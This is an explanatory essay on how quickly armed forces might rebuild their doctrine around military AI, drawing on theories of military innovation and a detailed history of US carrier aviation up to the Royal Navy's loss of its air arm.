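# How fast armed forces could reorient their doctrine around AI-enabled defense

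## What does it mean to reorient doctrine around AI-enabled defense?

Military doctrine is the set of written and practiced principles by which an armed force expects to fight. Officers study it at staff colleges, units rehearse it in exercises, and ministries use it to decide what to buy. Armed services (armies, navies, air forces and marine corps, each with its own budget, careers and traditions) have had to rebuild their doctrine when a new technology changed what wins battles, as the aircraft carrier and the atomic bomb did. Artificial intelligence may force them to do so again. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler (2026) writes that the US military already uses AI to sort surveillance images and line up targets, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called on it to become an "AI-first" force.

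AI-enabled defense, broadly defined, means military power that depends on AI for sensing, deciding, targeting or steering weapons. A service has reoriented its doctrine around AI once most of the relevant units plan, train and organize on the assumption that it will be available, so they could not fight as rehearsed without it. A service can buy plenty of AI without becoming this dependent on it.

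### Doctrine, strategy, tactics and posture

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen treats doctrine as the military part of grand strategy, which is a state's theory of how to make itself secure by political, economic and military means. Doctrine covers which forces the state will use and how it will use them. Tactics, one level below doctrine, are how particular units and weapons are handled in a fight, though Posen concedes that the line between the two is not sharp. Posture is what forces a state has, where they are and what they are ready to do. Posen uses the word more narrowly, to mean a force's inventory of weapons, and argues that an outsider can often infer a service's doctrine from what it buys.

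A small country that fears a tank invasion might have a strategy of holding out until allies arrive. Its doctrine might be to let the tanks come in, then destroy them from the flanks with small, scattered missile teams. Tactics cover how one team picks its ambush site and gets away afterwards. Posture is the number of teams, where they are based and how many hours they need to deploy. The missiles are equipment, and the country could swap them for drones without changing anything else.

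The U.S. Air Force's *A Primer on Doctrine* describes doctrine as official advice that requires judgment, whereas policy is directive. The Air Force also distinguishes three levels of doctrine that change at different speeds. Basic doctrine, the most general beliefs about what air forces are for, changes slowly. Operational doctrine, on how to organize forces for a campaign, changes faster, though usually after a deliberate internal debate. Tactical doctrine, on the use of specific aircraft and weapons, is likely to change fastest because it is most closely tied to the technology. A claim that a service changed its doctrine in eighteen months is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which level changed.

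The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) reserves "doctrine" for how Army forces operate today. It calls proposals about future war "concepts", which are ideas for fighting differently that usually look 5 to 15 years ahead. A paper on how robots might fight in 2040 is a concept, even if it has "doctrine" in its title.

### Why a new weapon or a new manual is not enough

Scholars use the term "military innovation" for a large change in how a force fights, not just a purchase. *Unmaking modern strategy* (The World, 2022) reports that Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck define it as a change in the conduct of warfare designed to increase a military community's power. A change can meet this definition even if it fails in battle.

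In *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a 1999 study for the research institute RAND, Richard Hundley broke a military revolution into a chain of inventions. With drones, a technology such as image recognition makes possible a device, such as a guidance module small enough to fly. Engineers build the module into a system, the drone. Somebody then works out an operational concept, a way of using the drone to do a military job far better than before or to do a job nobody could do. Finally, the armed force develops a doctrine that sets the principles and a force structure, the units and commands that carry them out. The steps sometimes happen out of order, and an obstacle at any of them can end the process. Hundley thought there had probably been as many failed military revolutions as successful ones.

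The standard example of a break near the end of the chain is the spring of 1940. *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 *National Interest* essay by the defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich, points out that British and French armored forces roughly equaled Germany's in size and quality, and that both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But the Germans had also worked out how to combine them and built the organization to do it.

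Air combat offers a less famous case, in which forces had a capability for two decades without basing the way they fought on it. From the early 1960s, American F-4 fighters carried a radar and a missile, the Sparrow, that could hit an aircraft the pilot could not yet see. Israel had nearly 130 F-4s by October 1973. Yet Watts (1996), in *Doctrine, Technology, and War*, found that through the early 1980s American and Israeli crews very seldom used the missile successfully at that range.

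Manuals are no better as a guide, because armed forces do not always fight from them. Officers joke about doctrine, and the Modern War Institute's *What Is Army Doctrine* repeats a line attributed to the Marine general Jim Mattis that it is "the last refuge of the unimaginative." Watts gives the example of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. Its main ideas, including precision attacks on many kinds of strategic target from the first night, came largely from a few officers around Colonel John Warden, and the Air Force had not officially adopted those ideas. Mainstream Air Force thinking at the time favored gradual escalation and strikes on the Iraqi army in Kuwait, and planners at Tactical Air Command had drafted a plan along those lines.

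The Army's primer describes doctrine as often the easiest and quickest thing to change, which is why the Army usually tries changing it first. Yet in histories of warfare, new ways of fighting take decades. Both accounts can be right if the primer is referring only to the text of doctrine. Writing the manual takes little of that time, and the rest goes into the other changes that a new way of fighting requires.

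### The checklist, and one battalion

American planners use a checklist called DOTMLPF-P, which covers doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and, as a later addition, policy. According to the U.S. Army War College's *DOTMLPF*, senior leaders approve a new force design only after planners have dealt with the shortfalls under every heading.

Suppose an American infantry battalion of several hundred soldiers receives two hundred small drones that can search an area and attack vehicles without a pilot. Doctrine writers have to decide whether the soldiers advance with the drones, follow behind them, or stay back and guard the launch teams. The commander also needs a way to keep the drones from attacking the neighboring battalion. To organize for the drones, the battalion can give a few to every platoon or take fifty riflemen from its companies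 to form a drone unit. The soldiers also have to train against an opponent who jams signals and hides, sometimes crudely. Steckler recalls US Marines who fooled an AI surveillance camera by using cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

Materiel includes the drones, batteries, spares, chargers and software updates, plus a steady flow of replacements if the battalion expects to lose thirty drones a week. Small airframes also limit onboard computing power. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that run on such hardware perform roughly 30 percent below their laboratory versions. Under leadership and education, company commanders have to learn when to distrust the software, and the schools that train them have to make room in their courses to teach this. Under personnel, the Army needs a job specialty for drone technicians, recruits to fill it, and promotions good enough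 to keep them. Facilities include workshops, safe battery storage and somewhere to fly.

Higher command can undo all of this with a policy that a person must approve each attack. The battalion then needs a working radio link to each drone, and an enemy can jam the link. Resistance to jamming was a main reason for wanting autonomy. The Air Force primer describes an older conflict between doctrine and policy, in which doctrine favors shooting at aircraft from beyond visual range but the rules of engagement require the pilot to identify the target by eye.

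These eight things can change at different speeds, and the battalion fights the new way only when the slowest of them is in place. Horowitz similarly argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that states need both the money for a new technology and the capacity to change their recruiting, training and operations. Even a single item can take years. Steckler describes how the Army set out to replace its physical fitness test in 2013, piloted a new test in 2017, declared it official in 2022, and replaced that one with another in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair because no enemy was pressing the Army to hurry, but a fitness test is also much simpler than a drone unit.

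### Which kinds of military AI would change doctrine

The term "military AI" covers both software that a headquarters could adopt next month and machines that would replace whole branches of an army. The main uses fall roughly into the following groups.

| Use | What the AI does | Fit with existing doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Sorts images, intercepts and reports; flags changes | Fits: the same staff do the same job sooner |
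| Target processing | Finds candidate targets and prepares them for attack | Fits at first; strains human review as volume grows |
| Planning | Drafts and compares courses of action | Fits while commanders choose; would shrink or reshape staffs if they relied on it |
| Logistics | Forecasts needs for fuel, parts and ammunition | Fits |
| Cyber defense | Detects intrusions and blocks them | Fits, if commanders accept responses too fast for a person to approve |
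| Missile and drone defense | Tracks incoming weapons and assigns interceptors | Fits for missiles; cheap drones in large numbers push the job from specialists onto every unit |
| Autonomous vehicles | Navigate, search and attack with little or no human control | Would overturn much of it |

Most American systems in use are of the kinds that fit. Steckler describes them as narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. The best known is the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from Palantir. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If both figures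 are right, target preparation no longer limits the pace of strikes, which probably depends instead on aircraft, munitions and the choice of what is worth hitting.

Steckler concludes that this speed has neither brought strategic success in Iran nor changed the nature of how America fights. That seems right on the evidence of the campaign, which was still an air campaign of a familiar kind. But faster target processing may yet require doctrine to change. At 5,000 targets a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have about seventeen seconds for each. A doctrine that assumes an officer weighs every target would then need either many more officers or much less scrutiny of each target.

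Autonomous vehicles are the hard case because a force built on them would expect to lose machines by the thousand and would have to rethink what its pilots, tank crews and riflemen are for. Steckler judges that using autonomous drones to full effect would require redesigning doctrine, force structure, training and supply together. As of August 2026, drones were not yet fully autonomous. Many in Ukraine used AI to help with navigation or the last stretch of an attack, but every unmanned system still needed at least one human pilot, and often a crew.

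### Two senses of "defense"

Ministries of defense use "defense" to mean everything their armed forces do, including attacks, and AI-enabled defense in the broad sense covers all of it. In the narrower sense, defense means stopping an attack. Posen sorts doctrines by their aim. Offensive doctrines aim to disarm the enemy, as German tank warfare did. Defensive doctrines aim to deny the enemy its objective, as the French did with the Maginot Line fortifications. Deterrent doctrines aim to punish an aggressor, as with France's small nuclear force.

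A defensive posture built around AI would rely on sensors, cyber defenses and interceptors such as Merops, an AI-powered anti-drone system that NATO demonstrated with live fire in Poland in November 2025. The hardware alone rarely shows whether a posture is defensive, because a drone that can find a tank on its own is as useful to an invading army as to a defending one. Posen quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis: "Arms procured to defend can usually be used to attack." An observer can learn more from the rest of the checklist, such as where the units are based, what they rehearse, and whether they have the fuel and bridging equipment to advance.

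### Four milestones, and when to start the clock

Four milestones are enough to compare one military change with another. The first working demonstration is when someone shows the technology doing its military job outside a laboratory. The first dedicated organization is a unit, command or office that works mainly on the new way of fighting and has its own people and money. The first official doctrine is the earliest service-approved publication on how units should fight with the technology. The final milestone is when most of the relevant force fights the new way. The Army primer provides a usable test for this in one of the casual definitions of doctrine it mentions, "what 51 percent of the force does."

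The milestones do not always come in that order. In 1991 the Air Force fought by ideas that were not yet in its official doctrine. A force can also reach the milestones with a doctrine that doesn't work. In the 1930s the Air Corps Tactical School, the US Army's school for airmen, taught that well-flown bombers could reach their targets in daylight without fighter escort. This became doctrine, but it proved wrong over Germany in 1943. In six missions between October 2 and 14, American crews lost 198 heavy bombers by Watts's count, about 37 percent of the command's average operational strength that month.

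How fast a reorientation appears also depends heavily on the dates chosen, as carrier aviation shows. An American pilot first flew an airplane off a warship in 1910. Britain's HMS *Furious*, which Horowitz and Pindyck treat as the invention of the carrier, dates from 1917. The US Navy commissioned its first carrier in 1922, and by 1944 fast carrier groups were leading its advance across the Pacific. The first American carrier came five years after *Furious*, but the carrier fleets of 1944 came twenty-seven years after it and thirty-four years after the 1910 flight. The five-year span measures how long it took the navy to acquire a carrier, while the longer spans include the time it took to change how it fought.

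How long reorientation takes also depends on which country is measured. Britain had the early lead in carriers, but Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* recounts that the Royal Navy then faltered in adapting its command structure and doctrine, while the American and Japanese navies embraced them. The timing of the final milestone similarly depends on which forces count as "relevant." For AI target processing, these are a limited number of headquarters, but for autonomous drones they are most of an army's combat units, so the milestone will be reached years later.

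Krepinevich puts the change from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships at roughly half a century, and the adoption of nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and the doctrine and organizations that went with them at roughly fifteen years. He considers the revolutionary part to be the recognition, over some fairly brief period, that the character of war has changed. That recognition might take a few years within a transition that takes fifty.

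AI has no agreed starting date either. If the change began in 2017, when development of Maven started, the US military was nine years into it in 2026. But Steckler notes that American weapons had used automatic target recognition and terminal guidance (the ability to keep heading for a chosen target after losing the link to the pilot) for decades before modern AI. Counted from those weapons, the change has been very slow, though it has barely begun if the starting point is the arrival of language models in Maven.

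## What makes armed services change, and what makes them resist?

Armies and navies have sound reasons to distrust a new way of fighting. A manufacturer can see from its sales figures that it misjudged a product, but an armed service may wait decades for a war to test its doctrine. Exercises provide only limited evidence. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of lecture notes from about 2000, fielding a full corps of two or three divisions costs so much that armies almost never do it. Officers who disagree about a new idea therefore cannot prove whether it works.

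Units also need to know what to expect of each other in combat. In an essay summarized by the Niskanen Center, Posen argues that armed forces adopt doctrine to reduce uncertainty, which they face more of than other government agencies do. The MIT notes suggest that if war is imminent, a poor doctrine that everyone agrees on may be better than none. Officers also have their careers to protect. A doctor can move to another hospital, but an infantry colonel has only one possible employer and stands to lose a great deal if the infantry becomes less important.

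According to the notes, broader changes should be harder to carry out, and new doctrine should be very hard to achieve in peacetime. Yet armed services have changed, sometimes quickly. Scholars disagree about why, and their explanations imply very different speeds of change.

### Civilians or admirals

Posen argues in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* that civilians force armed services to change. The book tests two theories on France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. According to organization theory, services want autonomy and certainty, so if left alone they will refine what they already do. According to balance-of-power theory, as threats grow, political leaders look harder at whether their armed forces could protect the country, and overrule the generals if they could not. Few politicians know enough to design a doctrine, so they look for "mavericks", officers with unconventional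 ideas, and protect them from their superiors. Posen found balance-of-power theory more useful, with Britain's air defenses as a leading example.

On this account, doctrine barely changes for years and then changes fast between alarm and war. The account's weakness is that alarm does not always produce action. France faced the same German threat as Britain but kept its defensive doctrine.

Rosen (1991), in *Winning the Next War*, argues that Posen gives civilians too much credit for military change. Politicians can order a service to change, but they usually don't control its officers' promotions. President Kennedy pressed the US Army to prepare for counterinsurgency, the fight against guerrillas. The Army could comply formally, but advising foreign troops did little for an officer's career, and the new way of fighting never took hold. Rosen also argues that mavericks such as Billy Mitchell,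 an airman who campaigned publicly for air power, lacked standing inside their service and often hardened its resistance.

In Rosen's account, peacetime innovation starts when respected senior officers conclude that the security environment has changed. They develop a "theory of victory", an account of how the next war will be won, and turn it into tasks that units can practice. Much of the early work happens in war games, before the equipment exists. The senior officers then create a path to high rank for people who specialize in the new tasks. Without one, a young officer who learns the new way of war ends up in a dead-end specialty, according to an earlier Rosen article quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014).

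Rosen's main example is Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first chief of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics. Aviators at first objected to taking orders from a battleship officer, but they came to value his skill in the Navy's internal politics. Rosen counts 24 years from 1919, when the Navy's General Board first considered naval aviation, to 1943, when the Navy published PAC-10, its doctrine for the Pacific fleet. He finds the same pattern in the Marine Corps' amphibious landings and the Army's helicopter units. Besides counterinsurgency, his other example of failure is the Royal Navy, whose carrier aviators lacked a comparable path to higher rank.

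A service can change faster by retraining senior officers than by waiting for junior specialists to rise through the ranks. An American officer usually needs more than twenty years to reach the lowest general or admiral rank, so a drone specialist commissioned in 2026 would get there around 2050. For aviation, the Navy trained established officers as observers, and the Army put some of its own through special classes. The Army sent its first airmobile division to Vietnam in 1965, eleven years after General James Gavin publicly called for a helicopter-borne cavalry and less than half the time carriers took.

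Posen and Rosen also disagree about British air defense. Rosen argues that the Royal Air Force had built much of the necessary command and warning organization before civilians intervened in 1937, so the civilians sped up a change already under way. If he is right, the short bursts of change that Posen describes depend on years of earlier work that outsiders hardly noticed. A defense secretary who demands an "AI-first" force can then expect quick results only where officers have already worked out how to fight with AI.

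### Rivals, habits and soldiers in the field

Pressure on a service to change can come from a rival service competing for its budget, as well as from civilians and admirals. When two services can claim the same mission, each has a reason to offer something new before the other gets the money. The usual references for this argument are Harvey Sapolsky's 1972 study of Polaris, the US Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, and Owen Coté's 1998 doctoral thesis on the Navy's missile program. The Navy set up its Polaris office in 1955, while the Air Force was building its own missiles, and sent the first submarine armed with the missile on patrol in 1960.

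Five years is fast, but one service could own Polaris. Changes that cut across services are likely to go very badly, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, because one service's aircraft or missiles then have to hit targets for another. General William DePuy, who rewrote US Army doctrine in the 1970s, found reforming his own service so difficult that he did not try to reform the Air Force as well. He more or less agreed to leave everything beyond a certain line on the battlefield to the Air Force. Rivalry between services might therefore speed up the adoption of drone squadrons, which one service can own, but do little for a network that lets a Navy sensor aim an Army missile.

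Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) attributes resistance to change to officers' beliefs about what is possible. In the 1920s French politicians cut compulsory military service to one year, largely for domestic political reasons. French officers were convinced that one-year conscripts could fight only tightly controlled, defensive battles, and they built their doctrine on that belief. Neither German strength nor the available weapons required this doctrine, and an army with different habits of mind could have planned something bolder with the same recruits.

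Theo Farrell found that armed forces also adopt beliefs from other countries. After independence, the Irish Army modeled itself on more powerful armies even where this did not suit Ireland. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that some air forces may likewise keep buying a few advanced crewed aircraft because they think a serious air force should have them, even if swarms of cheap drones would serve them better. If an admired force switched to swarms first, others could imitate that instead. Cultural explanations do not predict how many years a change will take, and Horowitz warns that they can become circular, because it is hard to tell whether an organization is open to a technology until it has tried to adopt it.

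All of these accounts treat change as a struggle, but Neads, Farrell and Galbreath (2023), in *Evolving towards military innovation*, think that scholars have exaggerated the conflict. Officers have to judge a new idea before anyone knows whether it will work, so their objections may be honest professional opinions rather than attempts to protect their part of the organization. Over time the debate can produce rough agreement, especially if officers have already used similar technology, as the Australian officers interviewed for the study had used digital command systems. Change then comes in small steps that add up. But past experience also shapes which changes officers accept. Those who learned to see computers as staff aids will probably accept AI more easily as a better staff aid than as a replacement for the staff.

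In most of this research, the innovators are generals, admirals and ministers. Adam Grissom, who reviewed the field in 2006, noted how little scholars knew about change that begins in combat units. Germany's 88-millimeter gun is an example of such change. Engineers began designing it in 1928 to shoot down aircraft. German crews in the Spanish Civil War fired it at Soviet-built tanks and found that it destroyed them. In 1937 a German army review of antitank weapons specifically rejected the gun for that purpose, but troops went on using it against tanks in the Second World War, with great success.

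Soldiers with an urgent problem can change what they do almost at once. The rest of the army learns of the change much later, if at all, because somebody has to write it down, train other units in it and pay for it. Neads and colleagues point out that spreading the change meets the same obstacles as any reform ordered from the top. Change from below therefore shortens the time to a first working demonstration much more than the time until most of the force fights the new way.

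### Who adopts, and how soon

None of these theories explains well why one country adopts an innovation and its neighbor does not. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains this with two variables, financial intensity and organizational capital. Financial intensity is how much money a state must mobilize to adopt the innovation. It depends on what each unit of hardware costs and on whether the technology has a commercial market or only military buyers. Organizational capital is a force's ability to absorb disruption. Horowitz expects more of it in forces that spend heavily on research, are relatively young, and define their main task broadly. An innovation requires more organizational capital if it changes that main task or threatens an elite, such as the fighter pilots who run an air force.

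Rich states are the first to adopt innovations that are expensive but not disruptive, and they keep their lead. If an innovation is cheap but disruptive, flexible forces can adopt it even if they are poor, and a leading power may fall behind. An innovation that is neither expensive nor disruptive spreads quickly and gives nobody a lasting advantage. Carrier warfare was both, so it spread very slowly. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt it and failed. Horowitz wrote that, as of 2018, China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

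Armed forces with access to the same equipment can differ greatly in how soon they change the way they fight. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country could get railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move and concentrate an army. The others then had to reorganize to catch up.

Horowitz's variables also help explain why some kinds of military AI are easier to adopt than others. The original Project Maven, which sorted drone video, was easy to adopt because it disrupted no prestigious job. Rosen would call that a reform, meaning a better way to do an accepted task, and would reserve "innovation" for a change in how a major part of the force fights. The X-47B, an experimental uncrewed aircraft that could take off from and land on a carrier, was harder to adopt. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance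 for the US military's failure to fund it further. Swarms of cheap drones would require still more change because they would challenge the long-standing preference for a few excellent machines over many adequate ones.

How widely military AI spreads depends partly on whether it comes from the commercial sector. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing hardware, but running it takes far less, and the finished software is easy to copy. If armed forces can adapt commercial AI, Horowitz expects many countries to have it soon. If the decisive uses have no real civilian equivalent, such as coordinating a whole battle at machine speed, a few leading powers could keep an advantage for much longer. In either case, the theory is better at predicting which forces and uses will come first than at predicting the year. It gives good reason, for example, to expect image sorting to arrive before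 swarms.

### Is AI more like a carrier or like electricity?

Scholars based most of these theories on particular weapons and the units that used them. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that AI is what economists call a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings most of its benefits through changes in other technologies and in how people organize their work.

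The electrification of factories shows why the gains from a new technology take so long to arrive. An owner who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the whole plant. Electric motors supplied just under 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. The full effect on productivity came in the 1920s, about four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb.

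Military electrification was slow and uneven. The British fleet had radio in 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Britain's navy first fired guns electrically in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of its battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central position. Some of the delay came from people protecting their authority. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because captains who could receive orders at sea would no longer have full command of their ships.

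Skilled people were scarce too. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, but one was formed only eight years later, after war broke out with Spain. Many sailors who became good at electrical work left for civilian jobs. By 1945 the British Army's corps of electrical and mechanical engineers alone had 158,000 members.

Early observers also guessed wrong about what electricity would do in war. Popular writers expected death rays, and Fiske, who understood the subject as well as anyone, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever." Some of the largest effects came through factories rather than weapons. Britain had 154 airplanes when the First World War began, and its increasingly electrified industry was building 30,000 a year by the end. An armed service that wrote its AI doctrine early could similarly prepare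 for the wrong use.

Submarines, which Ding and Dafoe use as a comparison, spread much faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. Russia adopted submarines fairly well, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the First World War, yet its army was far behind Britain's in electrical communications. One of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had 25 telephones. The Germans could listen to Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Ding and Dafoe infer that a determined state can master one weapon with a small group of specialists, but needs a broad civilian base of engineers and suppliers to exploit a general-purpose technology.

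This seems to contradict Horowitz's scenario, in which commercial AI spreads quickly and narrows the gap between strong and weak. I think the two are compatible if getting AI is separate from reorganizing around it. Many armed forces could obtain capable models within a few years, while only those with plenty of civilian engineers to draw on reorganize to use them.

Ding and Dafoe count from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s and suggest that AI's gestation could last until around the 2050s, which matches the forty-year lag in civilian industry. But they date the end of military electrification to the Second World War, about sixty years after the 1880s, and a lag that long would put the equivalent point for AI in the 2070s. They also cite evidence that new general-purpose technologies have taken less time to produce benefits over the years, which suggests an earlier date.

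There are other reasons to be cautious about the 2050s estimate. It rests on a single historical case, and some of the late dates in that case are odd. Ding and Dafoe date the army's adoption of electrically fired guns by the minigun of the Vietnam War, a specialized weapon that most soldiers didn't need. Electricity also helped decide wars long before it was widespread. The telegraph helped Prussia mobilize rapidly in 1870, and British radio intelligence did much to defeat German submarines in the First World War. Armed forces may also find it easier to start using AI, since much of it can run on computers and networks they already own, whereas electricity needed its own generators and wiring.

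AI as a whole is more like electricity than like an aircraft carrier, and Horowitz agrees. But navies wrote doctrine for what electricity made possible, not for electricity itself. One example was the dreadnought battleship, which used electrical communications and range finders to aim its heavy guns as a single system. An autonomous drone force would likewise be a particular way of fighting, with its own units and careers, built on a general-purpose technology.

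The aircraft carrier is therefore a better guide than the submarine to how long the drone force will take. Rosen's 24 years for the carrier, counted from the start of Maven in 2017, would end in 2041. The submarine's thirteen years would end in 2030, but they cover only the time navies took to acquire fleets. American submariners still had to abandon their prewar doctrine after 1941 and learn to hunt merchant ships. Electricity is a better guide to when AI will be used in everything from maintenance to command, and it makes the 2050s plausible even if drone units are common twenty years earlier.

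| Theory | What speeds change up | Expected speed |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian intervention (Posen) | A threat that alarms political leaders, and unconventional officers for them to back | Little for years, then rapid change before a war |
| Promotion path (Rosen) | Respected senior officers who open a route to high rank | About a generation; less if the service retrains senior officers |
| Competition between services (Sapolsky, Coté) | Two services that want the same mission | About five years to a first capability with Polaris; slow where services must cooperate |
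| Organizational culture (Kier, Farrell) | A good fit with what officers already believe, or an admired foreign model | No fixed span |
| Gradual consensus (Neads and colleagues) | Shared experience of similar technology | Continuous, in small steps |
| Change from below (Grissom) | Combat units with an urgent problem | Almost immediate in the unit; much slower across the service |
| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | Low cost and little disruption | Fast for tools that fit existing jobs; decades for changes like carrier warfare |
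| General-purpose technology (Ding and Dafoe) | A broad civilian base of engineers and suppliers | Around four decades or more for the full effect |

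## How long did navies take to build their doctrine around aircraft carriers?

The US Navy took 34 years to change to carrier warfare, completing the shift in 1944. That was three years after Japan first massed its carriers, but ahead of Britain, which had led at the start.

### Dating the American case

In November 1910 Eugene Ely, a civilian pilot, took off from the stationary cruiser USS *Birmingham* in Hampton Roads, Virginia. Two months later he landed on another cruiser in San Francisco Bay. These flights showed only that an airplane could take off from a ship and land on one. The British made the first attack from a carrier in July 1918. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Covered Wagon*, seven fighters, each with two 50-pound bombs, left HMS *Furious* for the German airship base at Tondern and destroyed two Zeppelins. Landing on *Furious* was so dangerous that the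 surviving pilots came down in the sea or in Denmark. The first milestone, a working demonstration, therefore falls in 1910 or 1918, depending on whether a flight without a military purpose counts.

The second milestone, a dedicated organization, came in 1921 with the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics. According to *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011), the bureau set requirements for new aircraft, drew up the aviation budget, ran pilot training and had some say over aviators' promotions. In March 1922 the Navy commissioned its first carrier, USS *Langley*, a converted coal ship. With a top speed of 15 knots, it was too slow to keep up with the fleet.

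Official doctrine is harder to date, because the Navy had written guidance on carriers well before it had good guidance. The Naval War College's *The Employment of Aviation in Naval Warfare* dates from 1937, and in 1939 Admiral Ernest King issued instructions that warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) finds that as late as the spring of 1943 the Navy had no definitive guidance on how several carriers should operate together. PAC-10, the Pacific Fleet doctrine issued in mid-1943, provided that guidance and allowed commanders to move carriers between groups without special training or new instructions.

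The last milestone came by early 1944, when Vice Admiral Marc Mitscher's Task Force 58 was fighting this way across the Central Pacific. The Navy had taken 22 years after creating the bureau to write the doctrine, and less than a year later a fleet was using it.

### War games and a crowded flight deck

In the early 1920s, officers at the Naval War College played war games with carriers that the Navy did not yet own. According to *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997), they learned that a carrier attacks in pulses, whereas a battleship can keep firing. Once a carrier's aircraft have left, it can do little until they return, refuel and rearm. The officers concluded that a commander should get as many planes into the air as possible, strike first, and target the enemy's carriers.

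The Navy often tested ideas from the games in its fleet problems, the large exercises it held each year. During the first, in 1923, *Langley* was being used for flight training, so the attackers used fifteen imaginary carrier aircraft. According to the U.S. Navy, these aircraft "bombed" the Gatun Dam on the Panama Canal. Officers then used the results of exercises and technical data from the Bureau of Aeronautics to update the rules of the games.

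Captain Joseph Reeves, who headed the tactics department at Newport, got the chance to try the ideas at sea in 1925, when he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft squadrons, with *Langley* as flagship. He was a battleship officer whose only aviation training was an observers' course, though he had commanded the same ship in 1913, when it carried coal. In a speech quoted by Sea History (2022), he told the pilots that "we must become a school before we can become an air force."

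*Langley* then carried about a dozen aircraft and a few utility planes. The crew kept them one deck down, but the elevator stopped about three feet above that deck, so a crane had to lift each plane onto it before takeoff and off it after landing. Reeves kept the planes on the flight deck instead. On carriers that worked this way, aircraft took off from the stern end of the deck, and after landing they taxied forward to park behind a barrier that protected them from the next plane to land (Naval Gazing, 2025).

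With this method *Langley* could carry 34 to 36 aircraft on the flight deck and six more below. In a mock attack on Hawaii in 1928, the crew launched 35 in seven minutes. Landings were slower. According to the chronology at HistoryCentral, a squadron made 127 landings in one day in August 1926, and it later needed 21 minutes to bring in 12 planes. It made the 127 landings in rough seas, despite the doubts of both its commander and the ship's air officer, Mitscher, who later led Task Force 58. The naval historian David Hobbs, quoted in Sea History, writes that no British carrier came near that figure until well into the Second World War, though most were larger and better designed.

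Reeves roughly tripled the ship's striking power in about three years, mostly by changing what people did on deck. A pilot from the squadron recalled in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Navy Spreads Its Golden Wings* (1961) that "no miracles occurred" and credited a steady program of training.

The U.S. Navy took much longer to accept the larger conclusion. In Fleet Problem IX, in 1929, aircraft from the new carrier *Saratoga* took the defenders of the Panama Canal completely by surprise. In 1932, aircraft from *Lexington* did much the same at Pearl Harbor. The official evaluations focused on what went wrong in the operations and contained little about what the attacks meant for strategy.

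Jones attributes this partly to battleship-centered thinking, but the admirals also had sound technical reasons for caution. Bombs of the 1920s could not sink a battleship, and carrier planes could not have lifted bombs heavy enough to do so. Torpedoes could sink one, but the pilot had to fly a nearly suicidal approach. A navy that scrapped its battleships in 1929 would have had to rely on aircraft that did not yet exist. Dive-bombing later solved much of the problem. *Doctrine is the True Center of Gravity for Force Transformation* (Wright, 2002) gives it a hit rate of 70 percent, compared with 7 percent for level bombing.

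### Moffett's protection

The work needed steady support while the aircraft improved, and William Moffett provided it as head of the Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until 1933. Because the bureau controlled its own money, he could pay for arresting gear and better engines every year without defending each item in the budget. He also protected Reeves from interference and accepted a high rate of damage to aircraft in training.

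Moffett worked just as hard outside the Navy. He courted members of Congress, urged prominent people to speak to the President, and supported popular films such as *Helldivers* (1931). Seapower's *Flight Ops in Washington D.C. a Century Ago* recounts that he came to favor making *Langley* an operational ship partly to strengthen his case in Congress. Billy Mitchell's campaign for a separate air force also helped, because the threat of losing its aviation gave the Navy a strong reason to show what its aircraft could do.

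Congress also required that aviators command aircraft carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations. The law is usually dated to 1926, though van Tol puts it in 1925. *Langley*'s first regular captain, Stafford Doyle, had not been an aviator. Under the new rule, a young pilot could hope to command a ship once his few years of flying were over, the kind of promotion path Rosen considers essential. Pilots still outnumbered the senior posts open to them.

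### Britain and Japan

Britain came out of the First World War with a clear lead in aircraft carriers. Besides *Furious*, it had HMS *Argus*, the first ship with a full-length flight deck, which entered service in September 1918. But in April 1918 the government had merged the navy's air arm into the new Royal Air Force. According to *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy* (Tritten, 1994), the admirals were preoccupied with German submarines and put up only minor opposition. The navy did not regain control of carrier aviation until 1937.

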